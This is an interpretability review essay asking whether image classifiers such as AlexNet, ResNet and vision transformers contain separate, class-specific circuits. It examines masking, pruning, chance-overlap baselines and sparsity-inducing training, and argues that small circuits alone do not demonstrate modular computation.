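Every weight starts with a probability of 0.9. At each step, the program draws a random mask from these probabilities, runs the masked network on examples of the chosen job, and adjusts the numbers to reduce

loss + α Σ l_i

The second term pushes every l_i down, so a weight tends to remain only if it is needed for the job. At the end, the mask keeps the weights whose probability is above 0.5. To choose α, Csordás and colleagues train a mask on the full task, raise α until accuracy begins to fall, then lower it slightly.

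They applied this to networks trained on CIFAR-10. A control mask, trained on all ten classes, showed which weights the network uses at all. They then trained ten more masks, each without the images of one class. For the output layer they used the control mask, because otherwise the mask training could have disconnected the missing class's output. Any damage therefore had to come from removing weights in the layers that detect features.

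Accuracy on the missing class fell by 40% to 60% in a small convolutional network and by almost 100% in ResNet-110, a much deeper network. Accuracy on the other classes fell only slightly in either network. The small network had been trained with dropout. Training it without dropout made the declines roughly a third smaller, which fits with dropout's tendency to make clusters in the weights more distinct.

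This is much clearer evidence of class-specific parts than Hod and colleagues found when they silenced clusters of units. The two results are compatible because Hod and colleagues formed their clusters from weights or correlated activity, without reference to classes, and silenced whole units, which may each serve several classes.

Without the weights for aeroplanes, the network tended to classify aeroplanes as birds or ships, probably because all three often appear against blue backgrounds. Removing the weights specific to cats improved accuracy on dogs, and vice versa.

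That last result suggests that some of the deleted weights, which Csordás and colleagues describe as solely responsible for one class, may be weights that the other classes use a little but are better off without. The loss probably still covered all ten outputs, in which case it rewarded masks that stopped the network from ever predicting the missing class. With cats missing, for example, training could delete a weight because it made some dogs look like cats, even if it also helped the network recognise horses or deer. Leaving the missing class's output out of the loss would remove this incentive.

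Learned masks can also create a computation that the network never performed. To check for this, Csordás and colleagues masked about half of a network's weights, in either the early or the late layers, and left the rest intact. Accuracy fell only slightly in nearly all cases, including the small CIFAR-10 network, so the masked layers still produced signals that the intact ones could use. The masks were also stable, as two trained separately for the same pair of classes had an average overlap of 0.93, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for repeated extractions in vision transformers.

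The amount of separation depends on the network's capacity. In experiments with arithmetic, the proportion of weights that two tasks had in common changed with the size of the network, and networks too small for their task tended to share more. A classifier with spare capacity may keep separate weights for aeroplanes simply because it has enough weights not to share them between classes.

### Specialising without reusing

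Csordás and colleagues distinguish two properties that people often expect of a modular network. It should specialise, using different weights for different tasks, and it should reuse the same weights when a task recurs. It is hard to say which tasks are the same in image classification, so they tested this with arithmetic.

To test for specialisation, they trained networks to either add or multiply two numbers, depending on an instruction. Both operations used the same input and output units, which encourages them to share weights. The masks for addition and multiplication shared many weights in the first and last layers but fewer in between, so the networks had specialised to some extent.

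One experiment tested whether a network reuses the same weights for the same operation. The network was given four numbers, a, b, c and d, and trained to output a + b and c + d through separate units. It learned two adders, although one could have computed both sums. In a fully connected network, deleting every weight that the mask for a + b had kept reduced accuracy on a + b from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on c + d was still 94%. In a recurrent network, accuracy after the same deletion was 2% on a + b and 100% on c + d.

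To check whether the method could detect sharing, Csordás and colleagues built a network in which sharing was certainly possible. They copied the input and output weights of one pair of numbers to the other pair, which made the two indistinguishable to the hidden layers. The masks then overlapped almost completely in those layers.

Their explanation is that ordinary networks have trouble moving information. To reuse the adder, the network has to bring c and d to the units that normally receive a and b, in the same format, and then send the answer somewhere else. But its weights transform signals as they pass them on, and learning to move a signal without changing it seems to be harder than learning addition a second time. Whether a network shares a circuit between two tasks therefore depends more on where their inputs and outputs are than on whether the tasks are alike.

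This account predicts that an image classifier's circuits for different classes will share much of the early layers, even if the classes have little in common, because all the circuits take the same pixels as input. The circuits should separate towards the end, because each class has its own output unit.

### Overlap by chance

Comparing class circuits directly requires a baseline, because even random circuits have some connections in common. Suppose two circuits each keep a random fraction p of a network's connections. A given connection is in both with probability p², and in at least one with probability 2p − p². The expected overlap is therefore about

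p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

| Kept fraction | Overlap expected by chance |
|---|---|
| 6% | 0.03 |
| 10% | 0.05 |
| 45.3% | 0.29 |
| 93% | 0.87 |

An overlap of 0.3 is strong evidence that the circuits share parts if they keep 6% of the network, but it is no evidence if they keep 45%.

The formula assumes that every connection is equally likely to be in a circuit. If circuits use some layers much more than others, chance overlap is higher than the formula predicts. For example, suppose a network has two layers of equal size, and each circuit keeps a random 93% of the connections in the first layer and 5% in the second. Each circuit keeps 49% overall, for which the formula gives an expected overlap of 0.32. The actual expected overlap is 0.79, because the circuits are nearly identical in the first layer. A fair baseline has to use random circuits with the same number of connections in each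 layer as the real ones.

Differences in circuit size, by contrast, lower the measured overlap. If one circuit keeps 30% of the network and another keeps 60%, their overlap cannot exceed 0.5, even if the smaller circuit lies entirely inside the larger one. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divide the shared weights by the size of the smaller circuit, which would give 1 here. This second measure needs its own chance baseline, which would be 0.6 for these two circuits.

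### A thousand circuits in AlexNet

Andrade and Konkle (2025), in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, extended the method of Hamblin and colleagues from single features to AlexNet's 1,000 classes. They scored weights the way ActGrad does, but used each weight's effect on the class's output unit. Four images per class were enough for a stable ranking. They then deleted weights from the lowest score upwards, first in the fully connected layers and then in the convolutional ones, until the circuit's performance fell below a threshold.

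To test each circuit, Andrade and Konkle ran the full network on photographs but took the output for one class, say zebra, from the pruned circuit instead. The circuit's score is the share of zebras that the network still recognises, minus the share of other photographs that it labels as zebras. Pruning can raise or lower an output on every image alike, so they fitted one constant per circuit to correct for this. On new photographs, the circuits scored 47.5% on average, or 90.9% of the unpruned network's 52.3%.

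On average, a class seemed to need about half of the network's connections. Andrade and Konkle report an average "sparsity" of 45.3%, with a standard deviation of 16.2 percentage points, but don't say whether this is the share of connections kept or removed. They describe trying "increasing circuit sparsities" until accuracy fell too far, which suggests the share removed. But Hamblin and colleagues, whose paper Konkle co-wrote, use "sparsity" for the share kept and still call the smallest share, 0.1%, the "highest sparsity tested", so "increasing" sparsity could also mean keeping fewer connections. The class circuits therefore more likely keep 45.3% of the connections than 54.7%.

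Most pairs of circuits were highly similar, though some classes had clearly separable circuits. Chance accounts for some of the similarity, since it alone gives circuits of this size an overlap of 0.29, or more if they use the layers unevenly. The order of pruning could also have contributed. If pruning the fully connected layers used up most of the permitted loss of accuracy, the convolutional layers could be pruned only a little, and all the circuits would share most of those layers.

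*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, 2025), an abstract from May of the same year, reports a very different size for class circuits in AlexNet. A median of 5.0% of the connections was enough for 85% of the unpruned network's substitution accuracy. The required accuracy was slightly lower, but that seems unlikely to explain a ninefold difference in size. The choice of measure may have mattered more. On this measure, the circuits scored highest, at 188% of the full network's score, with a median of 13.3% of the connections left.

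Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle conflicts between competing pathways, and that pruning removes some of this interference. A less interesting possibility is that some circuits scored higher because they predicted their class too often, which could have happened if the May measure didn't subtract false alarms. For example, if the full network recognises half of all zebras, a circuit that gives a very high zebra output for every photograph would recognise all of them, or 200% of the baseline, but would also classify every car as a zebra.

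Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026) present the latest version of the method in *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*. They report circuits for all 1,000 classes that use 6% of the network and are 2% more accurate than the unpruned version. They changed the method to set the amount of pruning in each layer according to how much accuracy fell when that layer was pruned, which should help with the tendency of gradient scores to favour small layers. They also began pruning excitatory and inhibitory connections separately.

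Suppose a class's output receives ten excitatory signals of 1 and 80 inhibitory signals of −0.1, for a total of 2. Pruning by size alone removes all the inhibition before any excitation, and the total rises to 10. Removing half of each kind leaves 5 − 4 = 1, which is weaker but keeps excitation and inhibition in the same proportion. This matters if, as Hamblin and colleagues suspect, a detector needs many separate inhibitory connections to avoid responding to lookalikes.

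The drop from about 45% to 6% presumably reflects the change in methods more than any difference in AlexNet. Both figures are upper bounds, so the smaller one is more informative. The earlier finding that most circuits are highly similar also needs to be checked with the new circuits, because large circuits with unnecessary connections will overlap regardless of the classes.

The 6% mostly describes the fully connected layers. In PyTorch's version of AlexNet, two of these layers hold about 96% of the weights that a class's output can depend on. If the 6% counts individual weights in a network of that size, each circuit has about 3.4 million weights, and nearly 2 million of them are in the sixth layer, where the circuits keep 5.2%. The five convolutional layers have about 2.5 million weights in total, so a circuit could keep half of those and still come to 6% overall.

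The circuits keep about 93% of the first layer, and the share declines through the convolutional layers. So a class may depend on much of the convolutional network even if each feature is sparse, because the class draws on many features.

Sharing between classes also declined with depth, as expected from the routing account. By the sixth layer, the median connection appeared in only 3 of the 1,000 circuits. But if each circuit keeps 5.2% of the layer, the average connection must appear in 52 circuits, so the more widely used half must appear in at least 101 on average. That implies a typical overlap between circuits of at least 0.05, about twice the 0.03 expected by chance. Some of the rarely used connections may have weights close to zero and be of little use to any class, which would raise the overlap without any meaningful sharing.

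Andrade and colleagues also pooled the circuits for animate classes and compared them with those for inanimate classes. The two sets grew more separate through the early convolutional layers, and many connections in the later fully connected layers served almost exclusively one set or the other. This suggests that some of the network's divisions correspond to broad groups of classes.

### Related classes in vision transformers

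*Seeing Through Circuits* compares classes in two vision transformers, ViT-B and OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP). Each edge in its graphs carries the output of one attention head or MLP to a later part of the network. All heads in a block receive the same selection of inputs, which keeps the graph manageable. By my count, that leaves about 2,000 edges in a 12-block model with 12 heads per block.

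The method tests these edges one at a time, replacing the signal on each with the signal from a copy of the photograph in which a program has painted plausible background over the object. If the class's score hardly changes, the method removes the edge permanently and tests the next one on the reduced circuit. On ViT-B, circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges classified images of their own class almost perfectly. The best of the faster methods, which ranked edges by gradients, needed about ten times as many edges for comparable accuracy. As in AlexNet, the apparent size of the circuits depended heavily on the method.

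Ten per cent of this graph is only about 200 edges, but each edge carries a whole vector for every token, so a small circuit can still contain a great deal of complexity that the edge count doesn't show. Two classes could also share an edge but use entirely different directions within its vectors, so a large overlap between their circuits doesn't rule out separate computations.

In OpenCLIP, circuits overlapped more when their classes were related. The circuit for Pembroke corgis shared many more edges with that for Cardigan corgis than with those for revolvers or tench, a kind of fish. The revolver circuit was closest to those for rifles and assault rifles. Chance overlap depends on the sizes of the circuits and their use of layers, not on what the classes look like, so it would not produce this pattern. Noise in the extraction does not explain it either, because related classes also overlapped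 more when Żukowska and colleagues counted only the edges that appeared in all 20 reruns. The sample is fairly narrow, though, as the paper's list of extraction settings covers 20 classes, nine of them dog breeds.

Żukowska and colleagues also merged the circuits of two classes and found that the merged circuit could tell the classes apart without further training. They take this as a sign that the model has separable mechanisms. But when they extracted circuits directly for telling two classes apart, most of the edges were also in both classes' individual circuits, which suggests that the classes share mechanisms. This comparison probably exaggerates the sharing, because they pooled each class's edges over many reruns, and a larger pool is more likely to contain any given edge.

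### Distributed, specialised or partly shared

Neuroscientists have a similar disagreement about how the brain recognises objects, and Andrade and Konkle use it to set out three pictures of a classifier. They make different predictions about class circuits:

| Picture | What breaks when one removes a class's circuit | Overlap between circuits |
|---|---|---|
| Fully distributed | All classes | High in every layer |
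| Strictly specialised | Only that class | Close to zero |
| Partly shared routes | Mainly that class and related ones | High early on, lower in later layers, higher for related classes |

Csordás and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with a fully distributed network, in which every class uses nearly everything, because masks could destroy performance on one class and spare the other nine. AlexNet's first layer is roughly distributed in this way, so classes don't have strictly separate circuits there. Strict specialisation also fails because different corgi classes share so much with each other.

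The idea of partly shared routes comes from Prince, Alvarez and Konkle (2024), in *Contrastive learning explains the emergence and function of visual category-selective regions*. They trained an AlexNet without labels, by teaching it to give different views of the same photograph similar representations. They then found the units that responded selectively to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, silenced each group in turn, and recorded how much accuracy each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes lost. The average correlation between the losses from two groups was only 0.02, and for faces and scenes it was −0.21. If the groups were interchangeable parts of a distributed code, silencing each one would have damaged much the same classes.

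Prince and colleagues also examined an untrained AlexNet, a control that most work on circuits lacks. In its sixth layer, 14.6% of the units passed the test for selectivity, compared with 35.7% after training. But their preferences were much weaker and did not carry over to a second set of images. Reliable specialisation therefore comes from training, even when the training involves no classes. However, silencing units doesn't show how much of the earlier network the groups share, so it cannot distinguish strict specialisation from pathways that share early layers and then diverge.

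How classes could share circuits is easier to see when we know which objects make up each class. In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) made 20 artificial classes by pairing objects from ten ImageNet classes, such as a tabby cat with pyjamas or a sports car with a loafer. They finetuned InceptionV1 on these pairs and traced circuits for the single objects through its last three layers. When they cut the circuit for sports cars and showed the network a sports car with a loafer, it still detected the loafer but not the car, and spread its prediction about equally over all the classes that contained a loafer. Accuracy rose slightly on classes that didn't contain the object whose circuit was cut.

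The classes with a sports car in them shared a circuit for it, a kind of reuse that Csordás and colleagues failed to find in arithmetic. Their explanation can account for the difference, because a sports car reaches the network through the same pixels in every class, and the network does not have to move it anywhere first. Rajaram and colleagues designed the classes so that sharing would be useful, so their result is weak evidence of how often sharing happens in ordinary classifiers. In this network, the natural module detected an object that several classes had in common. The edges that the two corgis share in OpenCLIP might similarly detect dogs in general, short legs, or large ears, but the overlap alone is not enough to determine which.

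## Whether sparse circuits imply modular computation

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* studied pruned networks partly because, in living things, pressure to keep connections few plausibly leads to modularity. The same idea makes it tempting to infer modules from small circuits. Written out, that argument has three premises:

1. Each feature or class depends on only a small part of the network.
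2. The parts that different features or classes depend on are largely separate.
3. Removing one part leaves everything that depends on the other parts working.

A network that meets all three is functionally modular, but the size of its circuits is evidence only for the first.

The circuits for zebras and trucks could each keep 5% of a network's connections and still overlap by very different amounts. They might share no connections, or they might overlap by about 0.03, as random circuits of that size would. They might also be identical except for the last few connections, which lead to different outputs. In that case, removing the zebra circuit would also stop the network from recognising trucks.

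When a classifier has many classes, even small circuits must overlap. A network can hold at most 20 non-overlapping circuits that each use 5% of its connections, and an ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes. For every class to have a separate circuit, the average circuit could use no more than 0.1% of the connections, far below the 6% that Andrade and colleagues reported for AlexNet. At 6%, only broad groups of classes could have separate circuits.

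Separate circuits don't guarantee the third premise either. Suppose the truck output receives 2 from the truck circuit, 5 from the zebra circuit and −5 from a unit outside both circuits, for a total of 2. The truck circuit shares nothing with the zebra circuit and also gives 2 on its own, so it looks faithful. But deleting only the zebra circuit leaves 2 − 5 = −3, and the network no longer recognises trucks. Extracting a circuit removes everything else at once, so it doesn't test the effect of removing only one other part.

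Conversely, removing the weights that only one class uses can leave the other classes mostly unharmed even if the circuits overlap, because masks like those of Csordás and colleagues keep the shared weights. Removing the class's entire circuit would be a much harsher test.

### Separate clusters with shared jobs

Clusters in the weights aren't enough to show separate jobs without looking at circuits. Two clusters can do the same job, as the backup copies in networks trained with dropout probably do, and a few connections between clusters can carry a lot of information.

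Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, measured how separate two parts must be before they specialise. They used the same kind of two-halved recurrent network as in their earlier work. The network has to output one half's digit if both digits are odd or both are even, and the other half's digit if not. If p is the share of possible connections between the halves that are present, the structural modularity is

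Q = (1 − p) / (2(1 + p))

This equals one half minus the share of all connections that cross between the halves, so Q is 0 for a fully connected network and 0.5 for two isolated halves. In the first version of the study, Béna and Goodman compared Q with three measures of specialisation:

| Possible cross-connections present (p) | Share of all connections that cross | Q | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|---|
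| 18% | 15% | 0.35 | Little or none |
| 11% | 10% | 0.40 | One measure begins to rise substantially |
| 1% | 1% | 0.49 | The other two begin to rise |

The published version used 25 units per half instead of 100 and found the same pattern, with weak specialisation above 0.4 and a sharp rise close to 0.5.

The threshold is probably so extreme because the two halves need to exchange very little information. Each half needs to send only one bit, and even the full identity of its digit takes fewer than four bits. With 100 units in each half, p = 1% still leaves 100 connections in each direction, so the connections can easily carry this information unless they are very scarce.

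Specialisation also depended on the inputs. It disappeared when the two digits were usually the same, because recognising one then revealed the other. Béna and Goodman compare this to photographs, in which horses tend to appear on green backgrounds and cars on grey ones. When both halves received both digits, the halves divided the work mainly if each was too small to recognise both. Csordás and colleagues found more sharing in networks that were too small for their task, so the effect of having too few units may depend on whether the shortage is in a single module or the whole network.

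These networks are tiny, and the measures cover only the two built-in halves, so they would miss a division of labour that cut across the halves. Still, the task was almost ideal for separate modules, and they did not form even though 85% of the connections were inside the halves.

### Pruning a vision transformer

Zhang tested whether modular weights imply simpler decisions in DeiT-III. The main pruning method, Wanda, multiplies the size of each weight by the typical activity of its input and removes the weights with the smallest products. To recover accuracy after removing 70% or 90% of the weights, Zhang trained the model for two more epochs, either on the labels or to match the original model's predictions. The removed weights stayed at zero.

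To measure the structure, Zhang clustered the units in each MLP block and compared the normalised cut with that of shuffled copies. The difference is the modularity gap, which is larger when the weights are more modular. Pruning to 70% doubled the gap, from 0.27 to 0.54. When Zhang shuffled the surviving weights only among the surviving positions, the gap was 0.33, so most of the added structure came from the pattern of removed weights.

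If these clusters did separate jobs, the circuits for different classes should have become smaller or overlapped less. Extra training changes a model even without pruning, so as a control, Zhang finetuned an unpruned copy in the same way. Its modularity gap stayed at 0.27, but its accuracy fell from 83.7% to 81.6%. That is most of the way to the 80.4% accuracy of the copy with 70% of its weights removed.

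The circuits also have to match their models equally well, since a less faithful circuit can be smaller. For each class, Zhang measured Cohen's κ for every model's circuit, took the lowest value as the common target, and removed each circuit's lowest-ranked nodes until it only just reached that target. For the American alligator, the original model's circuit had a κ of 0.72 and the least faithful circuit had 0.68, so trimming reduced the original model's circuit from 16.7% of the nodes to 15.8%.

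The table gives averages over 100 classes, with pruned models that recovered on labels:

| | Original | 70% pruned | 90% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modularity gap | 0.27 | 0.54 | 1.03 |
| Circuit size, share of nodes | 15.0% | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Circuit size, share of surviving weights | 22.8% | 24.2% | 24.9% |
| Nodes shared by nearly all classes, relative to circuit size | 17.7% | 18.4% | 19.7% |

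The circuits became slightly larger and no less shared. In the 70%-pruned copy trained on the original model's predictions, they contained 15.6% of the nodes. About a third of the classes had smaller circuits after pruning, but the average increases are larger than sampling error would explain. In a separate comparison with the finetuned control, finetuning alone added 0.24 percentage points, and pruning added another 0.58.

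The evidence that pruning doesn't shrink circuits is stronger than the evidence that it enlarges them. Replacing a random 10% of nodes with their average activity (mean ablation) left the original model with 76% of its accuracy, the 70%-pruned copies with about half, and the 90%-pruned copies with almost none. Pruned models may therefore need larger circuits only because mean ablation damages them more. In a test on 20 classes, Zhang instead replaced nodes with their activity on other images. One 70%-pruned copy still had larger circuits than the original, but a 90%-pruned copy showed no clear difference. No variation of the method produced a reliable decrease in circuit size.

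Pruning did reduce the number of weights in the circuits, to about a third at 70% pruning and a ninth at 90%, so someone tracing individual connections would have fewer to follow. But it removed weights throughout the network, and the circuits contain at least as large a share of the remaining weights as they did of the original ones, so the decisions are no more concentrated than before.

### Circuits that a class needs but does not own

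In the original model, 2.66% of all nodes, or nearly 2,000, appeared in at least 90% of the 100 class circuits. In random circuits with the same number of nodes in each location, only 0.19% of all nodes would appear that often. Circuits for related classes, such as two kinds of reptile, had an average overlap only 0.023 higher than circuits for unrelated classes.

Although the circuits share a large common core, an experiment by Zhang suggests that they are specific to their classes. Zhang removed 70% of the original model's weights without further training, which lowered the log-probability of the correct class, then restored the removed weights that joined two nodes in a class's own circuit. These were a few per cent of the weights in the model's blocks, but restoring them reversed 93% of the fall. Restoring the same number of weights from other classes' circuits or from random nodes reversed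 at most 42%.

Accuracy on American alligators, for example, fell from 92% to 48% and returned to 92% when Zhang restored the alligator circuit. Restoring the circuit undid 94% of the damage, while restoring weights outside the circuit from the same layers and with similar pruning scores undid 8%, so the circuit's advantage was not due to containing more important weights in general.

The circuits therefore contain what their classes need, but they overlap. The alligator circuit includes nodes that nearly every class uses as well as nodes that matter more for alligators. Restoring it undid 79% of the damage to alligator recognition, while restoring other classes' circuits undid 28%. Restoring weights can't show whether a class could lose its circuit without harming the rest. To test the third premise, one would prune only inside the alligator circuit and measure accuracy on the other 999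 classes.

### Building sparsity or clusters into training

Training can produce much smaller circuits than Zhang found after pruning. Gao and colleagues trained language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Because they still calculated updates for the zeroed weights, a connection could return at any point in training if it became useful.

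They then extracted circuits for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for that task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Across the tasks, circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Ablating a circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on its task, which supports the first premise.

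It is weaker evidence for the second. The four main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine, so other tasks may well use the same components. Counting edges also favours weight-sparse models, because any group of nodes in one has few edges. Zhang's pruned circuits shrank by edge count too. But counting edges probably doesn't explain the whole difference, since the circuits that Drori extracted from weight-sparse models usually had fewer nodes too, though they weren't always faithful.

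Gao and colleagues had trouble scaling the method beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), lists instability and scalability as the method's main limitations.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, rewarded clusters directly. For a layer whose units they had divided into groups, they measured

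C = (sum of squared weights within groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

In an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, the best division they found into two groups had a C of about 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a random division. They then trained networks to increase both C and accuracy, with four groups fixed in advance.

This made the circuits for individual classes smaller. The ordinary network's circuits had 61% more parameters on average. The connections between groups made up less than 0.4% of the network's parameters, so removing them can't directly account for the difference, and Golechha and colleagues conclude that the circuits had reorganised. A simpler effect may explain part of the difference. If a class uses only one group, then once the connections from the other groups are cut, anything that fed only into those connections no longer affects the output, so the circuit can leave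 it out.

Clustering did not make the groups more specialised. Golechha and colleagues ran the network with only one group active, then with only that group silenced. In the clustered network, one group was sufficient and necessary for recognising trucks, but arbitrary groups of units in the ordinary network also specialised in particular classes. When they finetuned the language model GPT-2 in the same way, the groups became less interchangeable, yet for about 80% of the examples no group could give the right answer alone.

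*Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) also reports sparser circuits after training for modularity.

Another approach rewards groups for handling different inputs and leaves the weights alone. Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a fully connected layer of a small convolutional classifier into groups. For each photograph, only the most active group passes on its output. A softmax turns the groups' activity into a set of shares q, and the training objective includes the penalty

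(average of H(q) over photographs) − H(average q)

H is entropy, which is zero if one group has the whole share and highest if the groups share equally. With four groups, the penalty is lowest, at −ln 4 (about −1.39), when every photograph strongly favours one group and all groups are favoured equally often. It is zero if every photograph goes to the same group or if every photograph divides its activity equally among the groups. The penalty does not use class labels.

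On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for an ordinary network. The choice of group carried 0.65 nats of information about a photograph's class, out of a maximum of 1.39. In the ordinary network, the identity of the most active group carried 0.04 nats. Classes of the same broad kind, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance.

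That information shows where photographs go, but not which classes depend on each group. In the submitted version of the paper, Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group it used most, silenced the groups one at a time and recorded the fall in accuracy in percentage points:

| Network and layer | Fall on the group's own classes | Fall on other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competing groups, second layer | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
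| Ordinary, second layer | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Competing groups, third layer | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Ordinary, third layer | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

In the second fully connected layer, the gap was almost the same as in the ordinary network, even though the choice of group carried 18 times as much information about the class. Competition made a clearer difference in the third layer. In both layers, the other classes still lost around ten points when a group was silenced, so the groups are only partly separate. All the groups also take their input from the same convolutional layers. Rossigneux and Haroun say that dividing one to three layers isn't enough to claim modular computation in the whole network.

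### Whether sparsity has to come first

Zhang offers an untested hypothesis for why pruning gave disappointing results while Gao and Golechha's networks had smaller circuits. Training can organise a computation around sparsity, whereas pruning removes weights from a computation that dense training has already organised. The pruning scores also ignore classes, so nothing in the procedure favours separate circuits for different classes.

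Work on language models suggests that attention can be made sparse even after ordinary training. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) took two trained models, GPT-2 and OLMo-7B, and gave each link between two tokens in each attention head a gate that could close completely. They then continued training to minimise the expected number of open gates while keeping the prediction loss close to its original value. Only 0.22% of the attention links remained active in GPT-2 and 0.44% in OLMo.

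Circuits in the sparsified models needed 5.4 to 97 times fewer attention links, but the total number of active links had fallen more than 200-fold in both models, so the circuits used a larger share of the remaining links than before. The number of heads is more informative, because the method did not delete any heads. Circuits needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads across the main tasks, and on a simple copying task the number fell from 61 to 9. Some of the computation had therefore moved into fewer heads, long after the original training.

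*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) reports that changing the units gives smaller circuits from trained language models. The method replaces a dense weight matrix with two sparse ones, joined by a new set of units. For example, suppose 100 inputs feed 100 outputs through 10,000 connections, but every output depends only on the sum of the inputs. One new unit that calculates the sum needs 100 incoming and 100 outgoing connections, so the layer can compute the same function with 200 connections. In such a case, the simple structure was already in the layer but was hard to see in the original units.

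Zhang's hypothesis therefore needs to be narrower. Changes made after training can yield smaller circuits if the network can reroute its computation under continued pressure for sparsity, as in Draye and colleagues' models, or if the method introduces better units. Zhang's pruned models met neither condition. Their remaining weights could adapt for only two epochs, with the pattern of removed weights fixed and no further pressure for sparsity.

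Even this version relies on comparisons between different kinds of model, task and circuit. A fairer test would compare three copies of DeiT-III with the same number of nonzero weights. The first would have sparse weights from the start of training, as Zhang suggests. The second would start as the finished dense model and lose connections gradually, with the option of restoring them later. The third would be the model that Zhang pruned once. Comparing the number of nodes in their circuits at equal κ would show whether early sparsity matters or only the freedom to reorganise. Testing for modules would also require measuring how much the circuits overlap and how many other classes the model recognises less accurately when one circuit is removed.
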